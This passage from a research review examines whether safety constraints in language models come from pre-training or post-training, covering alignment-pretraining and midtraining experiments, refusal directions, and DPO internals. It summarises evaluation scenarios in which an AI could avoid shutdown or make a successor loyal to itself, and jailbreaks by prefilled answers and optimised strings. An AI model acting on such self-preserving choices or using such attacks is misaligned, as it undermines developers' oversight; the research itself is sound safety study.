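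The researchers also compared two versions of Llama 3 8B, one fine-tuned on LIMA's 1,000 examples and the other on 1,000 mathematics problems. The LIMA version solved 14.7 percent of the test problems, while the mathematics version solved 46.5 percent. Yet GPT-4o rated the LIMA version's response as better 84.4 percent of the time. Zhou and colleagues had relied on similar preference judgements, which may have made 1,000 examples look more adequate than they were.

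Vergara-Browne and colleagues reply that the hypothesis is about reaching a high score, not the highest possible one. Raghavendra writes in a later summary that further fine-tuning is useful but the gains are small for the cost of the data. The two positions are therefore closer than they first appear.

Neither group tested safety, but Bianchi and colleagues did. They found that 500 to 1,000 safety examples were enough for a large improvement, though they tested direct requests, not jailbreaks. The Olmo team used about 110,000 safety prompts in supervised fine-tuning. A few hundred examples may teach a model to refuse obvious requests, but it probably needs many more to handle disguised requests and harmless ones that sound dangerous.

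### From "cheap to add" to "already there"

Suppose two base models can both identify harmful requests, but one refuses 60 percent of them and the other refuses 2 percent. After fine-tuning on the same 300 examples, both refuse 90 percent. The fine-tuning strengthened an existing constraint in the first model and created one in the second. We therefore can't infer from the number of examples whether fine-tuning created a constraint or strengthened one.

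Bianchi and colleagues found a model like the second one. They asked the LLaMA model trained without safety examples whether it thought violence against women was a "migrants issue". Models typically answered such questions with a safe "no", but this one tended to comply when told to write a reason why it was. The model could evidently reject a hateful claim when asked about it, and the safety examples taught it to also refuse instructions to argue for one.

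This evidence is limited because Alpaca training may have already taught the model to reject such claims. Disagreeing with a claim is also not quite the same as recognising that a request is harmful. Comparisons of models' internals, covered in a later section, test recognition more directly.

Task complexity has a similar limitation, because a short program shows that the model has the concepts a rule depends on, but not that it was already inclined to follow the rule. "Refuse requests that could hurt someone" and "answer every request" are both short instructions, and a base model that understands them may be able to follow either, but it can't already have been following both. Likewise, Bhatia and colleagues moved the same Llama model to either side on abortion.

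Comparing how many examples a base model needs to learn each of two opposite rules would be more informative. If 100 examples taught it to refuse harmful requests, but teaching it to comply equally reliably took 10,000 examples of similar quality, pre-training had probably already made refusal more likely. None of the small-data studies described here made this comparison.

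## Changing the pre-training text and keeping post-training the same

Researchers can also test the role of pre-training directly by pre-training several models on texts that differ in one respect, giving them all the same post-training, and comparing the results. This reverses the removal experiments, which kept the base model and changed what came after it. The method is expensive. *Alignment Pretraining*, a paper from Geodesic Research, estimates that each of its models cost about 35,000 dollars in computing time, although the models are small by current standards. The researchers could afford only one training run per condition, so we can't tell how much two models trained on the same text would have differed by chance.

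### Four models with different text about AI

The Geodesic team tested whether descriptions of AI systems in the pre-training text affect how a model behaves when its prompt identifies it as an AI. They compared four models with 6.9 billion parameters, each trained on about 550 billion tokens. The first was trained on ordinary web text, and the second on the same text without documents that discuss AI or portray other intelligent non-human beings negatively, which were about 9 percent of the total. The other two were trained on the ordinary text plus about 1 percent of synthetic documents, such as news articles, research papers and plot summaries, in which an AI system faces a high-stakes decision. In one model's synthetic documents, the AI always takes the aligned action, which respects its developers' intentions. In the other's, it always takes the misaligned action.

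To test the models, the team had Claude Opus 4.5 write 4,174 scenarios based on blog posts, podcasts and textbook chapters about AI safety. Each scenario offers two actions, and the misaligned one would help an AI pursue almost any goal, for example by avoiding a shutdown. In one scenario, an AI is designing its successor and can make the successor loyal either to the developers' goals or to the AI's own. The synthetic documents covered 2,671 of the scenarios, with about 2,800 documents of each kind per scenario. The team wrote no documents for the other 1,503, to see whether any effect would carry over to new situations.

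All four models then had the same post-training, which used Olmo 3's SFT and DPO data but no reinforcement learning. The table shows how often each model chose the misaligned action. The prompt described each base model as an AI and each post-trained model as a "helpful, honest, and harmless" assistant.

| Pre-training text | Base, covered scenarios | Base, held-out scenarios | Finished, covered scenarios | Finished, held-out scenarios |
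|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 44.7% | 39.6% | 33.5% | 31.3% |
| AI documents removed | 30.9% | 21.7% | 27.7% | 23.1% |
| Misaligned examples added | 50.8% | 40.1% | 20.9% | 14.5% |
| Aligned examples added | 9.2% | 5.9% | 9.3% | 7.1% |

The aligned examples had by far the largest effect. They reduced the base model's misaligned choices from 45 to 9 percent, and a gap of 24 points remained after post-training. The reduction was as large on the held-out scenarios, so the model had not just memorised an answer to each question.

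Post-training alone had a smaller effect than the table suggests, because the finished models' prompt also included an instruction to behave harmlessly. When the prompt was only "You are an AI assistant", the finished model pre-trained on ordinary text chose the misaligned action 41 percent of the time, 4 points less than its base model. For the model pre-trained with aligned examples, the rate rose slightly after post-training, from 9 to 12 percent.

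### Why misaligned examples seemed to help

The model in the third row of the table, trained on misaligned examples, was the worst base model on the covered scenarios, yet after post-training it did better than the model trained on ordinary text. This is hard to explain, but the Geodesic team suggests that a model which has often seen bad behaviour may represent it more distinctly, which would make the behaviour easier to suppress in post-training. They cite earlier work that found something similar with toxic text.

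However, the improvement began before post-training. The model's rate of misaligned choices fell sharply early in mid-training, although the share of misaligned documents had not changed. The team found no error in their set-up that would explain this. They trained only one such model, so the drop could also be due to chance.

The result also depends on when the documents appear in training. The team trained further models, some with synthetic documents only in mid-training and others with them only in an extra 1 billion tokens at the end. These models were trained on about 500 million synthetic tokens, a tenth as many as the original models.

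| When the synthetic documents were added | Misaligned examples: base | Misaligned examples: finished | Aligned examples: base | Aligned examples: finished |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Throughout | 50.8% | 20.9% | 9.2% | 9.3% |
| Mid-training only | 67.2% | 42.3% | 6.0% | 13.8% |
| At the very end | 73.5% | 42.6% | 0.9% | 9.4% |

The finished models trained with late misaligned examples were worse than the model trained with ordinary text, which scored 33.5 percent. Misaligned text can therefore do lasting harm, and the third row of the first table doesn't show that it is generally useful. Aligned examples helped no matter when the team added them. An experiment on the last part of Olmo 2's pre-training, discussed in a later section, suggests that timing also matters for ordinary safety data.

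### What the scenarios can measure

The team presented each question in both orders, so a model that always picks the first option scores 50 percent, the same as one that picks at random. The model trained on ordinary text was the most inclined to choose by position. Its score of 45 percent may therefore partly reflect a weak grasp of the questions, and the 14-point improvement from removing AI documents may partly be an improvement in answering multiple-choice questions. Scores of 9 or 74 percent are too far from 50 to be explained this way.

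Another objection is that the documents resemble the test. The held-out scenarios come from different sources, but they also describe an AI tempted to gain power or deceive someone. A model could do well on them by learning one general rule, such as choosing the option in which the AI defers to people. The team also tried adding fiction about friendly AI systems, including a version of *Huckleberry Finn* with a loyal AI companion, but this helped much less than the targeted documents. The synthetic documents made little difference to general personality traits such as agreeableness. The models seem to have learned something fairly specific to the kind of decision described in the documents.

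Olmo 3's safety post-training data also deal mostly with misuse, such as requests for malware or toxic text, and rarely with an AI that might resist being shut down. In the optimal solution to the RLHF objective, if both actions in a scenario earn the same reward, their probabilities are multiplied by the same factor, so a base model that chooses the misaligned action 45 percent of the time will still do so after training. The base models' tendencies may therefore have persisted only because post-training offered little reward for changing them.

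A comparison in the paper's appendix supports this caution. The finished Olmo 3 7B, which was trained without the Geodesic documents, chose the misaligned action 13 percent of the time with the same prompt. Its post-training used much the same data as the paper's models but added reinforcement learning, and its pre-training was about ten times as long and included assistant conversations. Ordinary training can evidently come close to the 9 percent achieved with the Geodesic documents.

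The differences between the finished models largely remained after further fine-tuning on 728 million tokens of harmless Python and multiple-choice questions. But when the team fine-tuned them on bad medical, financial or sports advice, all four became broadly misaligned, and none of the pre-training texts consistently protected against this.

### When fine-tuning contradicts the documents

If pre-training documents mainly settle what post-training leaves open, a few contradictory examples in post-training might override them. Baines, Bostock and colleagues (2026), in *Stress-testing Alignment Midtraining*, tested this with models of up to 110 billion parameters. They invented a world in which an AI dispatcher assigns trading runs to ships' crews, either by choosing the cheapest crew or by following a charter that shares the work fairly. Before any fine-tuning, they trained the largest model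 on 190 million tokens of documents about dispatchers that follow the charter. They then gave it general instruction training and 8,192 examples of the task. In every example the cheapest crew was also the one the charter required, so the examples did not show which rule the dispatcher was following.

In test cases where the two rules conflicted, the model followed the charter 90 percent of the time. Another copy, trained on documents about profit-seeking dispatchers, chose the cheapest crew 92 percent of the time. Both copies saw the same task examples, so the earlier documents determined which rule each copy learned from them.

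The researchers then replaced 164 of the 8,192 examples (2 percent) with cases in which the dispatcher chose profit over the charter. The charter-trained model now followed the charter only 13 percent of the time, but in conversation it still described and endorsed the charter about as often as before. This is another reason to be cautious about the Geodesic results, because a model's answers about what an AI should do may not predict what it does in a task.

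The documents also gave only partial guidance on rules that the fine-tuning never demonstrated. Baines and colleagues fine-tuned the model on examples that clearly followed five of the charter's clauses, and tested it on the other two. It followed those two 53 percent of the time, compared with 19 percent for a model that had not seen the charter documents. The benefit was smaller when the documents described the two clauses without worked examples.

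The post-training method also mattered. In a smaller model, the charter documents raised charter-following by 34 points when the researchers taught the task with SFT, but by only 8 points when they used reinforcement learning without written reasoning. According to Baines and colleagues, researchers at Anthropic found that the effects of training on documents about a model's principles can persist through reinforcement learning, while researchers at OpenAI found that they tend to disappear when a model is trained to reason.

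These experiments used an artificial task, mostly with one run per condition, and added the documents late in training. Text spread over the whole of pre-training might be harder to override. Still, the experiments suggest that the 24-point gap in the Geodesic experiment depended on post-training that did not counteract the effect of the pre-training text.

### Rewriting harmful text

Refusal is a different case, because developers' post-training addresses it directly. Maini, Goyal and colleagues (2025), in *Safety Pretraining*, tried to teach it to 1.7-billion-parameter models during pre-training. They first had classifiers rate web text for harmfulness from 0 to 5. They then made four changes:

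- Llama 3.1 8B rewrote text with scores of 1 to 3 in an educational form. A web page showing an old postcard of a lynching, for example, became a conversation in which a parent explains the history to a child.
- Text with scores of 4 and 5 became dialogues in which one speaker makes a harmful request and the other politely refuses and explains why.
- Llama then turned these dialogues into articles about the ethical issues involved, which the paper calls moral education.
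- A special tag, inserted at random positions in harmful text, marked it as potentially unsafe. When the finished model writes, a modified search procedure can drop the continuations that are most likely to lead to this tag.

The base model trained on ordinary text completed 44 percent of harmful prompts, and the base model trained on text with all the changes completed 11 percent. After the same instruction tuning, which included refusals, both models had low rates. Someone who tested them only at this point might have concluded that the pre-training text made no difference to refusal.

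The difference reappeared when the researchers fine-tuned the models on school mathematics problems, which contain nothing harmful. The model with ordinary pre-training now complied with 38.8 percent of harmful requests, compared with 8.4 percent for the model with the full set of changes. The table shows the rate after this training as the researchers added the changes one at a time.

| Pre-training text | Harmful requests answered |
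|---|---|
| Ordinary web text | 38.8% |
| Only text with a score of 0 | 43.8% |
| Rewritten text added | 33.6% |
| Refusal dialogues added | 25.1% |
| Moral education added | 20.0% |
| Tags added | 8.4% |

Removing all potentially harmful text made the model slightly less safe. Maini and colleagues think that a model that has never seen such text can't learn how to respond to it. The researchers also had to use the tags from the start. When they used tags only in instruction tuning, the model complied with about 30 percent of requests after the mathematics training.

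This is good evidence that pre-training can make refusal more durable, but weaker evidence that ordinary pre-training teaches refusal, because the researchers added refusal dialogues to the text. In effect, they moved part of safety fine-tuning into pre-training. The dialogues were written by a Llama model that was already a finished assistant, so the preferences Meta had trained into it could influence the new model before that model had any post-training.

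The safer model may also refuse harmless requests. Maini and colleagues found no increase in refusals on 300 harmless requests that sounded dangerous. But another group later found that the released model refused to write an advertisement for diapers and a travel itinerary in the style of Shakespeare. It also scored 13 percent on a standard test of following instructions, compared with 27 percent for that group's own model with ordinary pre-training. The two models had different instruction data, so the pre-training text may not account for all of these results.

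### Safety labels between the sentences

In *Beyond Safe Data*, that group (Li, Tang and colleagues, 2026) argues that a model trained on safe text can still work out harmful answers from harmless facts. They demonstrated this in an artificial world of invented drugs and effects. Stating the effect of a given drug counted as harmless, even if the effect was dangerous, but naming a drug that would cause a given dangerous effect counted as harmful. The researchers removed every statement of the second kind from the pre-training text and trained the model to refuse such questions. When they wrote the start of its answer, the model still named a correct drug 31 percent of the time, because it could reverse the harmless statements. Removing every mention of a dangerous effect prevented this, but accuracy on legitimate questions fell from 73 to 54 percent. This kind of filtering removes an ability,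 so it does not create a constraint in the sense used here.

Their alternative is to add safety labels to the text. They split each pre-training document into segments of up to about 100 words, and a small classifier labelled each segment safe or unsafe. Each label follows its segment, and the document ends after an unsafe segment, so the model learns to stop when it has written something harmful. They trained 1.7-billion-parameter models on 100 billion tokens of educational web text with and without these labels. On a set of harmful prompts for base models, the labels lowered the attack success rate from 9.9 to 2.9 percent.

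The 9.9 percent for ordinary text is far below the 44 percent that Maini and colleagues reported for a base model of the same size on the same kind of test. The two groups used different pre-training data and possibly different scoring. Base models trained on ordinary text evidently don't provide a fixed baseline, even at the same size.

Li and colleagues also varied the labels in pre-training and in SFT separately. The table shows how often the finished models complied with harmful requests under two attacks. In the first, the attacker writes the opening of a compliant answer and lets the model continue. In the second, a program searches for a string of text that makes the model comply.

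| Labels in pre-training | Labels in SFT | Complies when the answer is started for it | Complies with an optimised string |
|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 64.2% | 35.7% |
| Yes | No | 65.5% | 60.2% |
| No | Yes | 17.7% | 7.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.5% | 1.6% |

Labels in pre-training did not help when SFT used ordinary answers, although they had made the base model safer. SFT without labels presumably taught the model to answer without them. When SFT also used labels, having them in pre-training cut the remaining failures by more than half. So the effect of the pre-training text depends on post-training, as the view that the stages interact predicts. Pre-training would have seemed irrelevant to this constraint in an experiment with only the first two rows, and important in one with only the last two.

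*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) describes a related method that also relies on matching post-training. The method adds first-person reflections, based on a written set of values, to about 10 percent of the pre-training documents. Fine-tuning on conversations then ties the character expressed in these reflections to the assistant.

The labels' protection also has limits. After fine-tuning on harmful examples, the model complied with 7 percent of harmful requests when the developer mixed in about 30 of the original SFT examples and made the model begin each answer with a label. It complied with 79.5 percent without these two measures, which a developer can't enforce once the weights are public.

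### Preference signals during pre-training

The experiments so far change what the text contains. Pre-training can also use a reward, which is normally used in the preference stage. In an early example, *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) trained models with only 124 million parameters on 3.3 billion tokens. They scored every sentence of the training text with an automatic toxic-language classifier trained on people's ratings of online comments.

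Of the five ways of using the scores that they tried, the most successful overall was conditional training. The researchers put a marker for "good" before each sentence with an acceptable score and a marker for "bad" before the others, and trained the model to predict the next token as usual. To generate text, they start with the "good" marker. If the model learns the training text perfectly, the probability of a sentence $x$ after this marker is

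$$p(x\mid\text{good})=\frac{p(x)\,P(\text{good}\mid x)}{P(\text{good})}$$

Here $p(x)$ is the sentence's probability without any marker. $P(\text{good}\mid x)$ is 1 if its score is acceptable and 0 otherwise, and $P(\text{good})$ is the share of acceptable sentences. If a fifth of the possible next sentences are insults, their probability falls to zero, and the probability of a polite sentence rises from 10 percent to 10/0.8, or 12.5 percent. The formula has the same form as the best solution to the RLHF objective, which also multiplies the starting probabilities by a factor that depends on the reward. But here the starting probabilities come from web text, and the model never learns to produce them without the markers.

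Conditional training lowered the average toxicity score of the generated text from 0.0141 to 0.0011. The model still learned from the toxic sentences, and did about as well as an ordinary model on general language tests. Korbak and colleagues then compared using the markers throughout training with adding them only for the last half or last tenth of the training tokens. They repeated the experiment with a rule-based score for personal information such as e-mail addresses.

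| When the scores were used | Personal information in the output (score, lower is better) |
|---|---|
| Throughout pre-training | 0.0013 |
| Last half | 0.0018 |
| Last tenth | 0.0023 |

Using the scores from the start also made the models harder to attack. It took ten rounds of automated attacks to get as much personal information from such a model as one round got from a model with late feedback. The researchers conclude that it is better to learn good behaviour from the beginning than to learn bad behaviour and then unlearn it. But the models with early feedback also had more feedback, up to ten times as much, so the experiment doesn't separate timing from quantity. Separating them would require giving a model the same number of scored sentences early in training and none later. These small models also don't follow instructions, so the results concern the text a model produces by default,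 not refusal.

Meta has since brought methods from the preference stage into pre-training. Tan, Lanchantin and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Improving Training & Thinking*, split documents into an opening and the 128 tokens that follow. The model in training generates up to 16 continuations of the opening, and a finished assistant evaluates them along with the original text. DPO then trains the model to prefer the best continuation over the worst. This raised the average safety score of a 1.4-billion-parameter Llama 2 base model from 76.9 to 91.1, while ordinary training on the same data lowered it to 75.5.

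Tan and colleagues also trained models from scratch, using a simpler method in which the model learns only from the better of two continuations. The safety score rose from 85.2 with ordinary text to 97.5. Most of this gain came from having an assistant rewrite unsafe passages, which raised the score to 96.7 without any judging. These scores call for some caution, because the model trained on ordinary text was rated safer than the Llama 2 base model even though its writing was much worse. The researchers saw the extreme case in another test, where a model trained on its own output without a judge produced safe but meaningless strings of words.

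With this kind of training, pre-training and preference-based fine-tuning are no longer separate sources of constraints, because the base model has already learned from preference pairs judged by an assistant that had its own preference training. If a developer left out the later preference stage and the model refused anyway, the refusal could still have come from preferences.

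## Comparing the internals of base and fine-tuned models

Nearly all the evidence so far comes from models' outputs, but two models can refuse the same request through different internal processes. Researchers therefore also compare activations, the numbers a model computes as it processes a text, before and after fine-tuning. If fine-tuning only strengthens a pattern learned in pre-training, the base model should already contain it.

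### How researchers find a direction

A model processes a prompt in layers, and in each layer every token has its own list of numbers, often several thousand long. To find the direction for a property such as truth, researchers choose a layer and a token position and record the list for many true and false statements. They then subtract the average for the false statements from the average for the true ones:

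$$d=\frac{1}{|T|}\sum_{s\in T}h(s)\;-\;\frac{1}{|F|}\sum_{s\in F}h(s)$$

Here $h(s)$ is the list of numbers for statement $s$, $T$ is the set of true statements and $F$ the set of false ones.

Suppose each list has only two numbers. Two true statements give (4, 2) and (6, 2), with an average of (5, 2), and two false ones give (1, 1) and (3, 1), with an average of (2, 1). Subtracting the false average from the true one gives the direction (3, 1). To classify a new statement with activations (4, 1), we multiply each activation by the matching number in the direction and add the results, which gives 3 × 4 + 1 × 1 = 13. The same calculation for the point halfway between the two averages gives 12. Since 13 is higher, we classify the new statement as true. A classifier that works on activations is called a probe.

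A probe shows only that the activations contain the information. Researchers test whether the direction affects the model's answers by changing the activations while the model runs. Adding (3, 1) to the average activation for false statements gives (5, 2), the average for true statements. If the model calls false statements true after this change, the direction influences its answers.

A fine-tuned model starts from the base model's weights, so its activations can usually be compared with the base model's. Cosine similarity is the usual measure of how closely two directions align. It is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles, and 0.6 for (3, 1) and (1, 3). A direction transfers if it works about as well in a second model as that model's own direction does.

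### The refusal direction

The refusal direction is a model's average activation on harmful requests minus its average activation on harmless ones. Intervening on this direction changes whether a chat model refuses. The 2024 experiment that found refusals in base models also tested whether the direction transfers between base and chat models.

In experiments on Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5, researchers took one direction from the activations of each base model and one from those of its chat version, then used both to intervene on the base model. Either direction could raise the base model's refusal rate on harmful requests above 88 percent, and could also make it refuse harmless requests. Intervening in the opposite way greatly reduced the base model's refusals. The researchers concluded that chat training had strengthened a refusal mechanism that these base models already used.

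The match was much weaker in LLaMA 1. The base model's own direction and that of Vicuna, the chat model built on it, could both still make the base model refuse more, but with its own direction it often answered that it did not understand the request or could not help. The intervention meant to reduce refusals barely affected the base model. It worked in Vicuna with Vicuna's own direction, but not with the base model's.

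Perhaps Gemma and Qwen shared a mechanism with their chat versions because, unlike LLaMA 1, they could learn from ChatGPT's refusals in pre-training. But LLaMA 1 is also a weaker model, and one case isn't enough to tell these explanations apart.

### Transfer in one direction only

*How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025), a later study, seems to contradict the results for Gemma and Qwen. It compares base models with their post-trained versions, mainly in the Llama 3.1 and Mistral families. It covers truth as well as refusal, and tests truth with simple statements such as "The city of Seattle is in France".

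A truth probe built from the Llama base model classified the instruct model's activations about as accurately as the instruct model's own probe did, with differences of less than 4 percentage points on all six test sets. Intervening with the base model's truth direction also changed the instruct model's answers about as much as intervening with the instruct model's own direction.

The refusal direction did not transfer in the same way. In Llama, the base model's direction had very low cosine similarity to the post-trained models' directions. The table shows how many of 100 harmless requests the post-trained models refused when the researchers added a refusal direction to the models' activations.

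| Post-trained model | No intervention | Its own direction | The base model's direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B after Tulu 3's SFT | 1% | 100% | 85% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Meta's instruct version | 0% | 100% | 8% |
| Gemma 2 9B, instruct version | 2% | 75% | 9% |
| Qwen 1.5 0.5B, chat version | 3% | 68% | 27% |

Interventions to reduce refusals gave a similar result in Gemma and Meta's Llama, where the base model's direction had little effect. But in Qwen, it worked nearly as well as the chat model's own direction. The Qwen result is better described as partial transfer, though Du and colleagues count it as a failed transfer.

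The 2024 experiment included the same Gemma and Qwen models, but it mostly tested the opposite transfer, from chat model to base model. Transfer can succeed in one direction and fail in the other. In the following invented example, the first number is how dangerous the topic is, and both models refuse if the second number is above 1.

| | Average for harmful requests | Average for harmless requests | Refusal direction |
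|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | (3, 0.3) | (0, 0) | (3, 0.3) |
| Chat model | (3, 3) | (0, 0) | (3, 3) |

Adding the chat model's direction to a harmless request in the base model gives (3, 3), and the base model refuses. Adding the base model's direction to a harmless request in the chat model gives (3, 0.3), and the chat model answers. Yet both models refuse by the same rule, and fine-tuning has changed only how strongly a harmful request raises the second number.

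The base model in this example could already refuse but had little tendency to do so. Successful transfer from chat to base therefore shows that the base model is able to refuse but not that it tends to. Failed transfer from base to chat doesn't show that fine-tuning built a new mechanism, because the base model's direction may contain more about dangerous topics than about refusing. That direction is the difference between two sets of requests, most of which the model answers. Before any intervention, the Llama base model refused only 21 percent of the harmful requests in this study.

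Differences in method could also make the transfer look worse. The 2024 experimenters adjusted how strongly they added a direction, whereas Du and colleagues always added it at its original length. In the example, adding four times the base model's direction would give (12, 1.2) and produce a refusal. This difference in strength can't explain why the base model's direction also failed to reduce refusals in Gemma and Llama, because the intervention used to reduce refusals depends only on where the direction points. In Llama, Du and colleagues also took the directions from different token positions in the base and post-trained models, which may have lowered their similarity.

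The first two rows of the table are harder to interpret. Du and colleagues suggest that DPO made Meta's instruct model less likely to refuse, so that the base model's direction no longer had much effect. But Meta's model and Tulu 3's SFT checkpoint share only a base model, so the difference between them could come from any part of their post-training.

In the same study, the direction from the Tulu SFT model made Meta's instruct model refuse 98 percent of harmless requests. The two developers had fine-tuned the same base model separately, yet their models had compatible refusal directions. Perhaps the base model already contained patterns that made such a direction easy to learn, or the two sets of training data produced refusal in similar ways.

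### Connecting concepts of harm to refusal

Directions are averages and show little about how a model gets from a request to a refusal. In 2025, interpretability researchers traced the steps in between in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a finished Anthropic model. They broke its activations down into features, which are patterns that each respond to a recognisable concept, and followed how some features activate others.

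Claude refused to write an advertisement for cleaning with bleach and ammonia, because mixing the two produces a toxic gas, but it would write one for either product alone. More generally, the researchers found features for particular dangers, such as backdoors in software, that also respond to ordinary text of the kind used in pre-training. These activate more general features for harmful requests, which respond mostly to conversations between a person and an assistant. The general features then activate features that produce a refusal.

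The researchers suggest that pre-training teaches a model concepts of many separate kinds of harm, and that fine-tuning connects these concepts to a general category of harmful requests and then to refusal. If so, refusal depends on both stages. The evidence is indirect, because they traced these steps only in the fine-tuned model, not in its base version. They also report that sets of features learned only from pre-training text included very few for refusal. But refusals are rare in such text, so this doesn't prove that the base model lacked refusal features.

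The study describes a similar mechanism for another constraint, declining to answer when the model lacks the information. Given the unfinished sentence "Michael Batkin plays the sport of", with no conversation format, Claude guessed "Pickleball". When a user asked which sport Batkin plays, it said it could find no record of such a person. In conversations, features that represent being unable to answer are active by default, and features for familiar people, such as Michael Jordan, suppress them. Fine-tuning appears to have tied this default to the assistant's role, while the ability to distinguish familiar from unfamiliar names plausibly comes from pre-training.

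More direct evidence comes from a comparison of base and instruct models from the Llama and Qwen families, with 1 to 72 billion parameters, which found similar structures in the late layers of both for telling harmful requests from harmless ones. Intervening on the relevant neurons changed whether the instruct models refused, but in the base models it changed only the content of the text. This suggests that these base models could distinguish the requests but had not connected the distinction to refusal. The 2024 results for Gemma 2 and Qwen 1.5 show that some base models have this connection, so base models probably differ in how fully they have developed it.

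### What DPO leaves in place

An early study of GPT-2 medium shows how preference training can suppress a behaviour without removing what produces it. The model has 24 layers and is now of historical interest only, but it was small enough to examine in detail. Lee, Bai and colleagues (2024), in *A Mechanistic Understanding of Alignment Algorithms*, first looked for the parts of the model that promote toxic language. Each layer contains a feed-forward block, whose output is a weighted sum of fixed vectors:

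$$\mathrm{output}(x)=\sum_i g(x\cdot k_i)\,v_i$$

Here $x$ is the activation that enters the block. Each vector $v_i$ makes some words more likely and others less so, and the matching vector $k_i$ determines when it does so. The function $g$ is close to zero unless $x\cdot k_i$ is clearly positive. The researchers trained a probe on about 560,000 labelled online comments and used it to find the vectors $v_i$ most closely associated with toxicity. Several of these made insults and swear words more likely.

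Lee and colleagues then trained the model with DPO on pairs of toxic and non-toxic continuations. On prompts chosen to provoke toxic text, its average toxicity score fell from 0.453 to 0.208. Yet the toxic vectors barely changed, and every part of the model had a cosine similarity above 0.99 to its original version. Many tiny changes across the layers had together shifted the activations, so that they triggered the toxic vectors less often.

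Suppose that a toxic vector has $k=(1, 0)$ and that a prompt produces the activation $x=(2, 1)$. Then $x\cdot k=2$, and the model adds the toxic vector to its output. If training shifts the activation to $(-0.5, 1)$, the product is −0.5 and the vector contributes almost nothing, although the vector itself is unchanged. Altering the weights that trigger just seven of the toxic vectors returned the toxicity score to 0.458, which supports this explanation.

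In this case, the model learned the toxic behaviour in pre-training and the constraint on it from the preference data. Small changes in weights are weak evidence that a training stage was unimportant, since here they cut toxicity by more than half. Lee and colleagues suspect that the changes stayed small because DPO penalises moving away from the starting model. However, they created the toxic continuations artificially, by pushing the model towards text that their probe rated as toxic. Ordinary preference pairs differ in many ways, so the changes DPO makes to a modern assistant may be less clear-cut.

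Broader measurements find that DPO and reinforcement learning can change a model's activations in opposite ways. Li, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *Tracing the Representation Geometry of Language Models from Pretraining to Post-training*, measured how many directions a model's activations make use of. They calculated the effective rank,

$$\exp\Big(-\sum_i p_i\ln p_i\Big)$$

where $p_i$ is the share of the variation along direction $i$. If two directions each account for half of the variation, the effective rank is 2, and if one accounts for 90 percent, it is 1.4. In a Llama-based model from the Tulu 3 family, SFT and DPO spread the activations over more directions, while RLVR concentrated them in fewer. By this measure DPO resembles SFT more than it resembles reinforcement learning. But effective rank doesn't tell us which behaviours have changed.

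### Character traits early in pre-training

The experiments above compare a finished base model with models fine-tuned from it. *Tracing Persona Vectors Through LLM Pretraining* (Moskvoretskii, Glandorf and colleagues, 2026) examines earlier stages of training, using 17 checkpoints from the pre-training of Olmo 3 7B. It covers four traits: evil, sycophancy, impoliteness and humour.

Base models don't reliably follow instructions, so the researchers gave them descriptions of a character called Alex. One description might portray Alex as harmful and another as harmless, and the model then continued a story about what Alex would do with a neighbour's lost wallet. A language model checked that each continuation was coherent and showed the intended trait. The researchers took the difference between the average activations for the two kinds of continuation as the direction for the trait.

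The first usable directions appeared after 0.22 percent of pre-training, or roughly 13 billion tokens. They may have formed earlier, since the method only works on a model that can write coherent text. The direction for humour developed more slowly and had barely emerged by the end. Directions from early checkpoints could still make the finished instruct model express the traits more strongly, so post-training had not replaced them. The results were similar for Apertus 8B, an open multilingual model, except that directions for evil taken from most of its pre-training checkpoints had almost no effect on the instruct version.

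The earliest directions had a cosine similarity of only about 0.3 to those at the end of pre-training. That is far above chance, because two random directions in a space with thousands of dimensions are almost at right angles, but a direction can evidently change a good deal and still work in a later model. Without a test of transfer, low similarity between refusal directions therefore does not show that the mechanism has changed.

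Moskvoretskii and colleagues also compared how strongly the directions affected Olmo 3 after each stage of post-training. SFT weakened only the effect of the impoliteness direction. The effects of the evil and sycophancy directions fell after DPO, and RLVR changed little more. The researchers conclude that DPO accounts for most of the suppression of unwanted traits.

For sycophancy, this result may be compatible with Blank and colleagues' finding that DPO made the same model give up correct answers more often, because the two studies measure different things. Moskvoretskii and colleagues report how much a trait increases when they add its direction, not how often the model shows it without that intervention. In an invented example, if a model's ordinary sycophancy score rises from 10 to 30 and its score with the direction added stays at 60, the measured effect falls from 50 to 30 even though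 the model has become more sycophantic. A weaker effect can therefore mean either that the trait is harder to induce or that the model already shows more of it.

The direction for evil also shows the difference between being able to portray a trait and tending to show it. In one set of tests, the base model's ordinary answers scored less than 2 out of 100 for evil, and adding the direction raised the score by 4 to 26 points, depending on the prompts. The model could therefore represent an evil character before post-training, but it seldom wrote like one. It also had to represent harmless characters, since its training text contains both. Similarly, a base model with a refusal direction can continue a text in which someone refuses, but the direction doesn't show how often the model would refuse on its own.

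### Represented but not used

A model can even represent a fact perfectly and answer as if the opposite were true. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, found this with statements that contain a negation, such as "The city of Bokaro is not in China". Laubrock compared probes with the models' own answers in six base models and their post-trained versions. The table shows how often a true statement received a higher score for truth than a false one, so guessing would give 50 percent. (The percentages are converted from the paper's sensitivity scores.)

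| Model | Probe on the base model | Base model's answers | Answers after SFT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 2 7B | 100% | 71% | 99% |
| Apertus 1.5 8B | 100% | 27% | 100% |
| Olmo 3 7B Think | 100% | 100% | 99.6% |

The Apertus base model contained the information but usually ranked the statements the wrong way round, which SFT corrected. Olmo 3's base model already ranked them correctly, perhaps because its mid-training data included instructions.

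These results also qualify the finding that the truth direction survives post-training. Du and colleagues tested its transfer on statements without negations. When Laubrock built a probe from such statements and applied it to negated ones, it was right 18 percent of the time in the Olmo 2 base model and 16 percent in Apertus. The probe seems to have detected whether a city and a country belong together, regardless of the word "not". After SFT, the same kind of probe was right 69 percent of the time in Olmo 2 and 98 percent in Apertus. Fine-tuning therefore changed how the general truth direction applied to negated statements, even though a probe trained on negated statements could separate true ones from false ones perfectly throughout.

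The paper's main test was whether a model could tell if a German text was written by a person or an AI. For textbook summaries, probes separated the two almost perfectly. Apertus's answers rated an AI text as more likely to be AI-written than a human one 62 percent of the time before SFT and 49 percent afterwards. Most models' answers became less accurate with post-training. In Olmo 2 and Apertus, the decline on textbook summaries came with SFT, and the preference stages added little to it.

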